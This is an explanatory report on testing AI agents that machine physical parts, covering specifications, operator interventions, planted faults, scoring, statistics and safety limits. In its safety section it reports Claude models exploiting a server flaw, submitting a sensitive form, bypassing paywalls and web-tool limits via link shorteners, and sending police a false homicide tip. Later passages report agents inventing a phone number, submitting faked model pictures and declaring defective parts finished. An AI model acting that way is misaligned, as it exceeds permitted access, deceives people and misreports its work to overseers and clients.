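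Most students earned full marks for proficiency on the first two parts, though many parts missed some of the exact requirements. One reason is that students didn't see the full criteria until they had finished, and they had no real chance to correct the part or make another. Lesser and Ghazinejad don't report the inspection results separately for the two groups, so it's impossible to tell whether the AI-generated toolpaths led to better or worse parts.

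Students in both groups took a written test in which they looked for about 26 planted problems in two sets of toolpaths. The AI group found 7 on average and the other group found 4.5. But the AI group also suggested six harmful changes, compared with one from the other group.

The AI group's lead may come from its training, which included correcting the software's mistakes. It could also be partly luck, because the AI group's scores varied widely (a standard deviation of 4.2, compared with 1.4 in the other group). Lesser and Ghazinejad call the difference significant but don't give the group sizes. With ten students in each group, for example, the difference of 2.5 would have a standard error of 1.4, which isn't enough to rule out chance.

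Students were best at spotting tool holder collisions, which the simulation flags automatically. The most useful finding may be that they were worst at noticing when something was missing, such as a bore that didn't go all the way through the part. Language models tend to leave out operations, as Andy's planning test showed, so a quick human review could miss the errors an agent is likely to make.

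The table shows who did each step for the physical objects in this section and for the filter circuit that the agent in *JARVIS* built.

| Object | Design | Production files | Physical work | Final check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex device | Agent | Not clear | Contract manufacturer | Not reported |
| Rockets | Agent and people | People | People | Safety officer and test flights |
| Student parts | Course material | Students, half of them with AI software | Students | Course staff |
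| Filter circuit | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |

None of these projects tested the whole chain, from a specification to an independent inspection of the physical part. The agent that built the filter circuit did the most work, but it tested its own result. The birdhouse project by George and colleagues includes a 3D print, but its AI verifier inspects pictures of the CAD model, so it can't detect a bad print.

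The X-ray mirror experiment came closer in its inspection step, because people controlled the measurements and the acceptance threshold, but the agent didn't have to plan how to clamp or cut anything. The student course, by contrast, already has a milling machine, gauges and a written inspection form. An agent could write the toolpaths in place of the students while people continued to run the machine and measure the parts.

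## Setting up an end-to-end test

An end-to-end test needs a machine, an inspector, and rules that everyone agrees on before the first cut. Writing the rules takes most of the work, because a machinist who fixes one bad instruction without reporting it can turn a failure into a pass.

Existing tests of manufacturing knowledge are little help here. *AgentAM* (2026), which describes an agent for metal 3D printing, notes that benchmarks for language models in manufacturing mostly test domain knowledge. For example, NIST's *Benchmarking Tools for AI in AM* describes a comparison of six models, all now old, on 25 scenarios about 3D printing. *AgentAM* also cites interviews with more than 30 companies, in which reliability, verification and auditability ranked ahead of model capability, so these benchmarks don't seem to measure what companies most want. A fabrication test should therefore leave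 a record that an outsider can audit.

### Choosing the parts

A good set of parts gets harder in small steps. This one starts with a plate that any working agent should manage and ends with an assembly:

| Part | Metal | Setups | Narrowest tolerance | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate with four holes, from bar already cut to size | Aluminium | 1 | 0.2 mm | Nothing; it checks that the test works |
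| Bearing block | Aluminium | 2 | 0.021 mm | A close fit |
| Bearing block with a threaded hole in each of two sides | Aluminium | 4 | 0.021 mm | More setups |
| Bearing block | Stainless steel | 2 | 0.021 mm | A tougher metal |
| Two blocks and a base, with a bought shaft | Aluminium | 5 or more | 0.021 mm | Parts that must line up |

Three of the five parts are versions of the same block. If an agent usually succeeds in aluminium but usually fails in steel from an identical drawing, the metal is the likely cause. All five are ordinary machine parts, which keeps hazardous content out of the test.

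The easiest and hardest parts are both necessary. If every agent fails the easiest part, the test itself may be faulty, and if every agent passes the hardest, the tester should add a harder one. *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco et al., 2026) used five programming tasks, ordered similarly by difficulty. In the main version of the test, four of the seven models solved the easiest task every time, and only one model ever solved the hardest.

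The number of setups is only a rough guide to difficulty. In the *MillBill* simulations, GPT-6 Astra scored 100.0% on some parts that needed six setups but 63.2% on one that needed four. Those simulations had no clamps. On a real machine, a chip can get trapped under the block at each setup, so the number of setups probably affects difficulty more.

The tester should keep most of the drawings unpublished, because a later model may train on any drawing and program that reach the internet. The tester can publish one example of each part and hold back variants, such as a block for a 26 mm bearing with its bolt holes in different places. An agent that does much better on the published block than on equally hard variants may have memorised it. Each run also sends a drawing to the company that hosts the model, so the tester should check how long that company keeps the data and retire drawings after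 a few rounds.

### Writing the specification

The document the agent receives has to contain every requirement the inspector will check. If the inspector will measure how square the bore is to the base, the drawing has to give a limit for it.

Even a careful specification can have two meanings. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) gave agents 13 CAD tasks and measured the results with a script. A mechanical engineer on the team then judged 81 of the parts without seeing the script's verdicts, and disagreed with 14 of them. Ten of these disagreements came from one task, an L-bracket with a 60 by 40 mm base and an 8 mm wall. The script included the wall in the 40 mm, while the engineer added it, which made the bracket 48 mm deep.

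To catch such problems early, two engineers can read each specification separately and list every dimension they would inspect. If the lists differ, the specification needs rewording. A machinist should then make the part from the same document before any agent receives it. Rodrigues and colleagues have a similar rule for their software, requiring a reference design to pass every check on a task before any agent's result counts.

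The agent should also submit a written list of its assumptions before anyone cuts metal. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) describes agents that build computer models of factories. The silent errors that remained came from misreading the specification, not from misusing the software. On the first version of one specification, the models' results differed by about 5%, and nothing in the models showed why. For the bearing block, a list that includes "bore 22 mm, general tolerance" would show the tester the mistake before the inspector measured anything. The tester shouldn't correct the list, since that would be an intervention.

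The agent mustn't be able to change its target later either. *LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, 2026) had agents build radio links on a real test bench. Each agent turned the request into a precise specification, which the software locked before testing the link. The software also rejected any specification below a minimum standard, so an agent couldn't make its test easier.

### Fixing the conditions

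The conditions decide what the result will mean, so the tester should write them down before the first run. For the bearing block they might look like this:

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent | Exact model version, reasoning setting, harness and prompt |
| Access | Agent writes all files and instructions, and a person carries them out |
| Tools | CAD library, toolpath software, simulator, list of the workshop's cutters |
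| Measurements | Any micrometer or probe reading the agent asks for |
| Budget | $50 of model use and two blanks |
| Time | Three working days, with up to four hours on the machine |
| Human acts | Clamping, loading tools, starting programs and measuring, as instructed |
| End of the run | Agent submits its final verdict, or the money, time or blanks run out |

The cap on model use is needed because a failing agent can use far more than a successful one. In the main version of the test by García-Carrasco and colleagues, the best model averaged 0.42 million tokens per run (tokens are the small chunks of text that models read and write). The smallest model used 77 million per run and never passed.

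Every run should start from the same state, with an empty folder, the same set of cutters and the vice in its recorded position. Shah and colleagues reset their bench before each run and hide earlier runs from the agent, which might otherwise find the right tool offset in notes from the day before. Testing whether agents improve with practice needs a separate series of runs.

### What the operator may do

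The operator follows the agent's instructions literally, for example "clamp the block with a 60 mm side against each jaw, resting on the 10 mm parallels, and tighten to 30 newton metres". If an instruction is too vague to follow this way, such as "clamp the block securely", the operator replies with a standard sentence that doesn't hint at the right answer, such as "Please specify position and force".

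This is hard for people who are good at the job. An experienced machinist wipes the vice jaws without thinking about it, which might save the bore. The rules should therefore cover such habits in advance, either by assigning the cleaning to the operator in every run or by leaving it to the agent. It also helps not to show the operator the drawing, because someone who doesn't know that the bore has a tolerance of 0.021 mm can't take extra care over it.

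A second person, who does see the program, watches for danger. This supervisor may stop the machine but may not advise the agent. The agent learns only that a safety stop occurred and, if the machine recorded the line number, where in the program it happened.

The operator logs everything that happens, including permitted acts:

| Time | Event | Intervention? |
|---|---|---|
| 10:42 | Agent asks for the block to sit "flat", and operator sends the standard request for detail | No |
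| 11:15 | Operator brushes away a chip that the agent hasn't mentioned | Yes |
| 11:50 | Supervisor stops the machine as the tool holder nears the vice | No, but the tester counts safety stops separately |
| 13:05 | Operator enters a wear offset of −0.004 mm, as instructed | No |
| 13:20 | Operator asks, "Are you sure about that offset?" | Yes |

The last entry may be the easiest to miss because the operator touched nothing, but the question told the agent where to look. A camera above the machine and a saved copy of every message let a reviewer check the log afterwards. If a reviewer finds unlogged help in a sample of the runs, the tester has to review every run.

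### How much the agent may see

An agent that fixes its own mistakes is more useful than one that needs somebody to point them out. The tester can tell the two apart by varying the feedback the agent gets. The benchmark by García-Carrasco and colleagues is a good model for this, although it is about firmware.

The agent reads a plain description of how a piece of equipment should behave. In the easiest task, a pump has to start when the level in a tank falls below 30 and stop when it rises above 80. Between those levels, the pump should stay on or off as it was, and it should switch off if the sensor sends no reading for more than a second. The agent writes a program that runs on a simulated controller connected to a simulated tank, and hidden tests check whether it works. Seven models tried five tasks under four feedback conditions, three times each, for a total of 420 runs.

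The table gives the passes out of 15 for three of the models, all since replaced by newer ones. It also gives a rough equivalent of each condition for the bearing block.

| What the agent may see | Equivalent for the block | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No results, and no tools for testing its program | Drawing only | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| Results of its own tests | Readings that it asks for | 14 | 9 | 4 |
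| Also pass or fail from the hidden tests | Also the inspector's verdict | 15 | 9 | 8 |
| Also details of each failure | Also the full inspection report | 14 | 12 | 10 |

GPT-5.4 did about equally well under all four conditions. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had more than twice as many passes with detailed feedback as with only its own tests, which suggests it could often repair faults but was poor at finding them.

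Some of the improvement may also come from extra attempts, because the first two conditions allowed one submission per run and the last two allowed as many as the agent could fit into an hour. The rise from 4 passes to 10 is 40 percentage points, which is smaller than the difference of about 44 to 49 points that García-Carrasco and colleagues calculate they would need for reliable detection with 15 runs per condition.

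A fabrication test can avoid the first problem by allowing the same number of blanks under every condition and reporting the success rate for the first block separately. The second row should be the main condition because it is closest to ordinary work, where a customer who orders a bearing block doesn't send the workshop an inspection report between attempts.

The rule for declaring a part finished also matters. In the CAD tests by Rodrigues and colleagues, agents that wrote a program once, without feedback, declared the part finished in 98% of attempts. In 14.1% of attempts, the part they declared finished was a valid solid but failed at least one check. That share fell to 3.2% when agents could measure their parts and the harness accepted "done" only after they had seen measurements of the final version.

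The rule itself seems to account for much of the improvement. Agents with the same measurements but without the rule submitted 14 wrong parts as finished in 156 attempts, compared with 5 for agents with the rule. In a workshop, an equivalent harness would not accept a final verdict until the agent had a micrometer reading from that particular block. The rule is sensible, but the tester should report it, because an agent might do worse without it.

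### Planting faults

A run in which nothing goes wrong shows little about how an agent handles trouble, so the tester can plant faults in some runs, including the chip in the vice and the other machine faults described earlier. A planted fault is fair only if the agent has a way to find it.

A worn tool is a good choice. Suppose the controller lists the radius of the finishing cutter as 5.000 mm, but the tester has loaded one that has worn to 4.990 mm. The program moves the cutter's centre round a circle with a radius of 6.005 mm, so the bore comes out at

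2 × (6.005 + 4.990) = 21.990 mm

which is too small. The agent can discover this by measuring either the cutter or the bore, and one more pass with the right offset will save the block. An agent that submits the block without measuring it has failed for a reason that the tester can name.

Wrong stock can be harder to notice. All the models in Andy's planning test avoided a bar that was slightly too short, but they could see its length in a list. A more difficult test would use a blank of the right size and alloy that is soft when the drawing calls for heat-treated metal. The delivery note should give the true condition, or the agent should have a hardness tester, because otherwise it could catch the fault only by luck.

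Someone other than the operator should plant the faults, so that the operator can't reveal them to the agent. The agent shouldn't know which runs contain a fault. Planting faults in a quarter of the runs is probably enough. The tester should report those runs separately from the clean ones. Otherwise, the overall pass rate would depend on how many faults the tester planted.

Testers learn more from a fault when they run it both with and without a component that might help the agent recover. *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) compares runs with and without a critic, a component meant to catch and repair mistakes, while deliberately disrupting the system's choice of tools. A tester could likewise give the agent the worn cutter twice, once with a tool sensor and once without. If the agent recovers only with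 the sensor, the workshop has reason to buy one.

### Scoring a run

The main result of a run is whether it produced a verified part, under the acceptance rule that the tester chose beforehand. The other scores show how the agent got there. Here are four invented runs:

| Run | Verified part | Blanks used | Model cost | Time | Interventions | False acceptances | First error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
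| 1 | Yes | 1 | $14 | 5 h | 0 | 0 | None |
| 2 | Yes | 2 | $22 | 9 h | 1 | 0 | Wrong offset at the machine |
| 3 | No | 1 | $11 | 4 h | 0 | 1 | Process plan ignores the bore's tolerance |
| 4 | No | 2 | $31 | 10 h | 0 | 0 | Bore too large in the toolpath |

Two of the four runs produced a verified part, but only one did so without intervention. The tester should publish both figures and include failed runs in the cost per verified part. The four runs used $78 of model time and six blanks, or $39 and three blanks per verified part.

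Run 3 is the worst result, even though it was the cheapest. The agent accepted a bad block and stopped, so a customer would have received it. In run 4, the agent rejected both blocks and reported that it had failed.

The tester finds the first error by checking the saved files in order. Suppose a bore measures 21.90 mm. If the CAD model has a 22.00 mm bore and the plan calls for 22.01 mm, but the programmed movements would produce 21.90 mm, the first error is in the toolpath. Later mistakes don't count towards this score, because the first may have caused some of them. When two people label the errors independently, their rate of agreement shows how reliable the labels are.

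García-Carrasco and colleagues also label failures by stage, which distinguishes failures that look the same in a pass rate. GPT-5.4 mini usually failed both of the hardest tasks in the main condition. On one, its program passed the basic tests but then controlled the simulated equipment incorrectly, while on the other it failed the basic tests. The first problem calls for better testing against the equipment, and the second for a better initial program.

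### The arithmetic of long chains

Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time at each of five steps: the design, the process plan, the toolpath, the setup and the cutting. If an error at any step ruins the block, and the errors are independent, the chance of a good block is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

So an agent that looks good in five separate tests would fail about two runs in five.

A second blank helps a great deal. If inspection is perfect, the agent always knows when the first block is bad and can make another:

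1 − 0.41² ≈ 0.83

Making one of the five steps perfect would have raised the rate only to 66%.

Real inspection is imperfect. If it misses a fifth of the bad blocks but never rejects a good one, the runs divide up like this:

| Outcome | After the first block | After the second block | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good block, accepted | 59.0% | 19.3% | 78.4% |
| Bad block, accepted as good | 8.2% | 2.7% | 10.9% |
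| Bad block, correctly rejected | 32.8%, all of which get a second blank | 10.7% | 10.7% |

About 78% of runs deliver a good block, 11% deliver a bad one that the agent accepted, and 11% end in a correctly reported failure. Roughly one in eight delivered blocks is bad.

These figures assume that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. An agent that has misread the drawing may well misread it again. If half of the failures always recur, a second blank with perfect inspection raises the success rate to only 74%. A tester can estimate how often failures recur by comparing the success rate on second blanks with the rate on first ones.

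The number of runs limits what anyone can conclude. These are 95% confidence intervals for an agent that passes four runs in five, using the exact binomial method:

| Result | Interval for the true pass rate |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% |
| 24 of 30 | 61% to 92% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |

Ten runs are enough to tell a promising agent from a hopeless one, but not to rank two good ones. The tester would need about 80 runs with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true pass rates of 60% and 80%.

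A tester learns little about other parts from ten runs of the same bearing block, so it's usually better to make one block from each of ten drawings. In the firmware benchmark, the simulated equipment behaves identically every time, so repeated runs vary only because the model does. In a workshop, the cutter, metal and temperature vary too. The tester can separate this variation from the model's by cutting one of the agent's programs on several blanks.

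### Baselines

An agent's 60% pass rate is hard to judge without knowing how well a person would do. A skilled machinist should attempt the same drawings with the same machine, blanks and time limit. If the machinist also passes only 60%, the drawings or the machine may be causing the failures.

A tester can measure how much the agent helps novices by comparing those who use it with those who work alone. Suppose 20 people with a day of safety training work alone and 4 of them make a good block, while 13 of another 20 succeed with the agent's help. The uplift is 45 percentage points, with a 95% interval of very roughly 18 to 72. Each person should take part under only one condition, because people learn from making their first block. The tester should assign people to the groups at random and publish the group sizes, which Lesser and Ghazinejad did not report.

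Unlike an operator who follows instructions literally, a novice working with an agent can ignore bad advice, notice a chip or watch a video. If novices do much better with the agent than literal operators do, human judgement probably accounts for much of the novices' result.

The software without the model is the cheapest baseline and perhaps the easiest to forget. In MillBill's case, it scored almost as well as the full system. Testing a model without the special harness is also useful. The agents Shah and colleagues tested completed 13 of 24 runs (54%) with ordinary coding tools and 79% with LoopHIL, which added instruments, expert notes and checks. Because LoopHIL added all of these at once, the experiment can't show which of them helped. Each model also tried each task only once under each condition.

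*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to report human baseline results and any important differences between the human test and the AI test. If they have no human baseline, it asks them to explain why and give another point of reference, such as the scores of earlier models. These requests would also suit a fabrication test. One difference to report there might be that a machinist hears chatter and feels how a gauge slides into a bore, while an agent may get only numbers.

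### Keeping the test safe

A milling machine can throw a broken cutter or crush a hand, so software that the agent can't change should enforce the safety limits. On the radio bench built by Shah and colleagues, ordinary code checks the power and frequency of every command before it reaches the transmitter. The code rejects any command that breaks a limit and returns an error to the agent. For a milling machine, the code would check the spindle speed, the feed and the travel of each axis. It would also check that the cutter is on an approved list and stays out of a forbidden zone around the vice.

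The emergency stop should cut power to the motors through its own wiring, independent of any software the agent can reach. A person should stand next to it whenever the machine runs a program for the first time. That first run can be in empty air, 50 mm above the block, and the second in machinable wax. Only a person should be able to restart the machine after a stop.

The agent may also need to buy things online, such as a reamer or a bar of steel, and it could take unintended actions on the websites it uses. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of such actions on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening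 services to get past limits in its own web tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

A test that looks harmless can go wrong. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

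For an agent that is shopping for a reamer, the sensitive form is the order page. A saved copy of a supplier's catalogue is enough for most tests and can't charge anyone. If the agent has to place real orders, a few rules keep the risk small:

- The network allows only a short list of supplier sites, and blocks link shorteners and everything else.
- The agent prepares each order, and a person approves and sends it.
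- A prepaid card limits total spending, in case the approver makes a mistake.
- Someone reads the log of web activity on the same day.

The approver checks only the safety, legality and cost of an order. If the agent orders a 20 mm reamer for a 22 mm bore, the approver should approve it. Commenting on the size would be an intervention, and the wasted reamer is part of the agent's score.

### Simulation, a hired workshop or a dedicated cell

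The prices in this table are rough assumptions for planning a test of the bearing block, and real quotes could easily differ by a factor of two.

| Where the test runs | Cost to start | Cost per block | Wait for a result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Low | A few dollars of model use | Minutes to hours | Leaves out clamping, heat and wear |
| Hired workshop | Low | $300 | One to three weeks | Staff may fix mistakes without saying so |
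| Dedicated cell | $400,000 | $50 | Hours | Results may depend on one machine |

With one remake allowed and perfect inspection, the agent in the earlier example uses an average of 1.41 blanks per run. Thirty runs at a hired workshop would therefore cost about $12,700. The dedicated cell saves $250 a block, so it would pay for itself only after 1,600 blocks, or about 1,100 runs. A laboratory that tests every new model on many parts might do that many runs, but a single study wouldn't.

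Speed is a better reason to own a cell. If a workshop takes two weeks to return each block, a run with two blocks takes a month, and a newer model may have replaced the agent before the study ends. The wait also keeps the agent from making some of its most useful decisions, such as choosing the last cut after measuring a bore halfway through.

Another problem with hired workshops is that they want to send their customers good parts. The contract should require the staff to run the files unchanged, follow the instructions literally and return every block, including scrap. It should also guarantee the full price for a bad block, so that nobody loses money by letting the agent fail. The workshop must still be free to refuse any program it considers dangerous, and a refusal goes into the log as a safety stop.

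A sensible order is to start in simulation, where a few hundred runs are feasible, and use the results to fix the prompts, the harness and any unclear drawings. Andy adjusted the planning test's prompts and checks in this way so that its scores would reflect the models' errors and not faults in the test. The tester then freezes the setup and tests new drawings on a real machine. Borrowing a university workshop for a week may be the cheapest way to do that, since it has the machine, the gauges, and staff who are used to watching beginners without doing the work for them.

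## What a pass or a failure says about autonomy

A verified bearing block shows that an agent, its software and the people around it together made the part. How much of that success is due to the agent depends on where the test ran and who helped. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) studies long, realistic tests that are run only a few times. They argue that one success under good conditions shows a task is feasible but is weak evidence of how reliably the agent would repeat it. For one pass in one run, the 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate is 2.5% to 100%.

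Unreported attempts weaken the evidence further. An agent that succeeds in only one attempt out of ten has an 88% chance of at least one success in twenty:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

### A pass through a hired workshop

A pass is weaker evidence of an agent's skill when a hired workshop's staff fix problems without reporting them. Suppose that with an operator who follows instructions literally, a skilled agent passes 80% of runs and an unskilled one passes 10%. If both kinds are equally likely beforehand, one pass raises the probability that the agent is skilled from 50% to 89%.

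If the same files go to a workshop whose staff fix, without reporting it, half of the runs that would have failed, the skilled agent passes 90% of runs and the unskilled one 55%. A pass then raises the probability that the agent is skilled to only 62%.

The workshop's repairs don't change how informative a failure is. They halve the failure rate for both skilled agents (from 20% to 10%) and unskilled ones (from 90% to 45%), so one failure still lowers the probability that the agent is skilled to 18%. Testing with a hired workshop is therefore a reasonable way to rule an agent out, but a poor way to establish that it's good. OpenAI's device, which a contract manufacturer built, is a pass of this kind.

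An outsider's acceptance is also a rough sign of quality. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, write a simple breathing-exercise app and submit it to Apple's App Store. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing and the agent had made up a phone number on the form. A workshop that ships a block without complaint may likewise have missed a defective bore.

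### A pass in an automated cell

A pass in which nobody touches the block is the best evidence of physical autonomy, because no machinist can have saved the part. But engineers may have chosen the jaws, the probing routine and the rules for generating toolpaths before the test began. MillBill scored almost as well without its language model, and a cell could likewise pass because of what its engineers set up beforehand.

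Whether the skill is in the model or the harness matters a great deal for predicting what the agent can do next, though not to a customer who just wants one block. Harness rules for milling rectangular blocks are little use for a thin, bent bracket, but a model's understanding of clamping might carry over to the bracket and improve with the next release.

Testers can separate the model's contribution from the cell's by running a much weaker model in the same cell. If the pass rate stays at 80%, the cell accounts for most of the success. If it falls to 20%, the stronger model was doing something the cell can't do by itself. Testers could check this further with a part from a family that nobody prepared the cell for.

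### A pass with human rescue

In the app experiment, the agent needed five interventions. Apple's rules or a software crash caused four of them. The fifth was avoidable, since the agent already had the login details it couldn't find. Kapoor and colleagues count only the fifth as the agent's shortcoming, and they acknowledge that classifying the crash as an infrastructure problem was a judgement call. They allow help because an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested can otherwise hide that skill.

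For the bearing block, restarting a computer after a power cut is harmless help, but correcting a wrong tool offset is not. Brushing a chip out of the vice is harder to classify, because a cheap air jet could do it, but the agent should have noticed the chip or asked for clean jaws.

A pass that needed human help supports a conditional claim, such as "the agent can make this block if someone else cleans the vice". The agent may be close to working alone if the missing step is easy to automate. But if a machinist had to work out why the bore was too small, the agent lacked the judgement a workshop would most want from it. When it's unclear how much the help mattered, the tester can run the same program on another blank without help.

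### Failures at design and at the machine

An agent that fails at design never gets to machine a part, so the run doesn't test its machining. The tester can give it a correct CAD model and let it continue, as long as they report this as a separate test. Design failures are also cheap to work on, because an agent can revise a file hundreds of times for the cost of a few metal blocks.

An agent may fail at the machine because it lacked either information or judgement. Repeating the run with an extra sensor, as in the earlier test with a worn cutter, can show which it lacked.

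Weak prompting can cause either failure. Kapoor and colleagues did two dry runs to find faults in their setup. They also told the agent that it was being evaluated and what help it could freely request, because otherwise it might have avoided asking for help it needed. Even so, they suspect their wording encouraged it to invent the phone number. An agent told to minimise interventions might similarly guess the vice force when it should ask.

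A failure shows that one model, with one harness, prompt and budget, couldn't make the part. To conclude that the model itself can't make it, the tester must first make several serious attempts to get better results. These attempts should use practice parts, since tuning the prompt on the test part could give away the answer.

### From one part to many

An agent that makes a familiar part may be recalling a published example. Kapoor and colleagues point out that when an agent has internet access, it's hard to tell whether it is skilled at a kind of task or has looked up one example. The internet also keeps growing, so the test will have changed if it is repeated a year later. Unpublished variants of the part help, but the tester needs many of them. For example, if an agent passes 9 of 10 runs on a published block and 4 of 10 on equally hard variants, chance alone would produce a gap at least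 that large about 6% of the time.

Recall is legitimate in ordinary work, where machinists reuse old programs all the time. It's only a problem if someone uses the result to claim that the agent can make unfamiliar parts.

One good block is also weak evidence about a production run. If an agent's process is centred in the bore's tolerance range but varies with a standard deviation of 0.010 mm, the first block has a 71% chance of passing, even though 29% of a long run would be scrap.

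Tool wear doesn't show in a single block either. In the earlier example, the bore shrank from 22.010 to 22.002 mm over twenty blocks. At that rate, an agent that never corrects the offset will make undersize bores before the thirtieth block.

Karvonen considers efficient production much harder than making one part, because it means comparing sequences of operations, designing good workholding and balancing cost, time and quality. An agent that takes five hours to make its first block passes the test, but a workshop with an order for 1,000 would also want to know how long the other 999 will take.

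### Will office work come first?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has predicted that AI will automate nearly all jobs at around the same time. Karvonen instead expects a period in which AI automates much office work but leaves many physical jobs largely unaffected.

One of Karvonen's reasons is a lack of data, since much of what machinists know is never written down, while programmers leave behind code and version histories. Feedback is also slow, because the only effect of a badly made part may be a higher failure rate years later. Practice is expensive too. Karvonen caused thousands of dollars of damage while learning the trade, and writes that a single mistake can cost hundreds of thousands.

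*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a fairly good measure of the office side. It collects 240 computer-based projects that professionals had already completed, in areas such as CAD, architecture and video. Half of them took a professional more than 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives 16.1% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. Newer models have since replaced Fable 5.

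Better harnesses and bigger budgets account for some of that rise. In the July tests, a second agent checked the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, while the other models had $50. But Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 reached only 8.3% and 6.3% with the checking agent, so the harness can't explain the whole rise.

Even a much higher score on the index would not show that AI can automate office jobs, because the index leaves out work that requires a team or conversations with the client. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

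The index also excludes physical labour, so it measures only one side of Karvonen's gap. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a project in which the agent must remodel an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. The agent delivers a 3D model and pictures, and the ring does not have to be cast.

No comparable figure exists for fabrication. A tester could create one by buying 100 ordinary parts from workshops, keeping the drawings, prices and inspection reports, and counting how many parts an agent can match. The gap would be the difference between two percentages.

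The two figures would still come from judges who differ in strictness. Evaluators for the index spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each project and might not notice a bore drawn at 21.9 mm. AI judges did worse, and 新智元 reports that they overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 also submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and a judge could detect the fakery only by opening the model.

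### Simulation, practice and feedback

Karvonen is unsure how long the gap will last but gives two reasons it might close quickly. AI systems that do AI research might find ways to learn from far less data, and robots could practice in simulation without breaking machines. Existing software simulates most machining operations accurately, but many other manufacturing processes have no good simulator. Williams expects roboticists to use GPT-6 Astra to generate simulated environments and training data, which might significantly speed up robotics.

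Researchers disagree about how much of a robot's work general models will be able to do. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model might eventually handle both the reasoning and the movements. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, thinks Astra is too slow to react to sudden changes. Astra is also too large to run on a robot, which would probably need a small local model for when the connection fails. Astra's size matters less in a milling cell, which stays in one place.

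Real practice may also be more affordable than Karvonen's argument implies, at least for small parts. At the rough prices from the previous section, 10,000 practice blocks would cost $500,000. One cell making ten blocks a day would take almost three years, while fifty would take 20 days and cost $20 million to set up. A large AI company could afford this. However, the agent would learn mostly about one kind of machine, and the same approach would be far more expensive for ship hulls or buildings.

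In *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics*, Quinn (2026) focuses on the speed of feedback. A programming tool can return detailed error messages in milliseconds, while ordering a protein from a laboratory takes far longer. Quinn notes that the most extreme forecasts of AI progress assume a system could get a new physical technology right the first time, with hardly any trial and error. For machining, the pass rate on first blanks measures this ability directly. An agent that gets 90% of unfamiliar parts right on the first blank hardly needs fast feedback, but one that needs ten blanks does.

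### Is design the easy part?

In *Superhuman Hardware Design Is The Easy Part*, written for the investment firm a16z, Keil (2026) expects AI to surpass human hardware engineers soon, perhaps very soon. Keil thinks the harder problem is the link between the computer and the physical world, which loses information in both directions. Planning the machining introduces variation because it depends on a machinist's judgement, and it is also difficult to get accurate measurements of the real object back into the computer.

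Keil describes four levels of hardware work: combining ready-made parts, making custom parts, building complex assemblies and relying on outside suppliers. The bearing block is on the second level. On the third, the product can fail even if every part passes inspection. If the drawing lets the height of the bore above the base vary by 0.1 mm either way, two blocks that pass can differ by 0.2 mm, and a shaft running through both may bind.

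The evidence so far supports only part of Keil's argument. Models have become good at reproducing a part from a drawing, but in the *LMBuild* tests they scored only about 20 out of 100 for designing objects that worked in simulation. Keil also tested models by having them help build a desk lamp, and found them not quite ready for professional hardware work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest models designed three working electronic devices from scratch. This is good evidence that they can do it, but three successes don't show how often their designs would work.

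### Checkable and open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and on open-ended tasks. In one of their projects, for example, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that agents wrote. A likely reason for the gap is that developers can train a model on any task a computer can grade.

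Fabrication falls on both sides, depending on the question:

| Question about the block | How to answer it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Is the bore within tolerance? | Measure it | Minutes |
| Will the process keep making good blocks? | Make and inspect a long run | Days |
| Will the bearing last? | Use it, or test it under a heavier load | Days to years |
| Was this the right design? | Ask engineers and the customer | No fixed time |

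Durability is probably the best example of Karvonen's slow feedback. The standard estimate of a ball bearing's life, which 90% of bearings should reach, is

*L* = (*C*/*P*)³ million revolutions

where *C* is the bearing's load rating and *P* is the actual load. A typical bearing with an outer diameter of 22 mm has a rating of about 3,300 newtons. Under a load of 200 newtons at 3,000 revolutions a minute, its estimated life is about 2.8 years of continuous running.

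A heavier load shortens the estimated wait to about eight days at 1,000 newtons, so a laboratory can get some evidence quickly. But the extra load doesn't speed up every kind of failure equally, and corrosion, for example, takes just as long.

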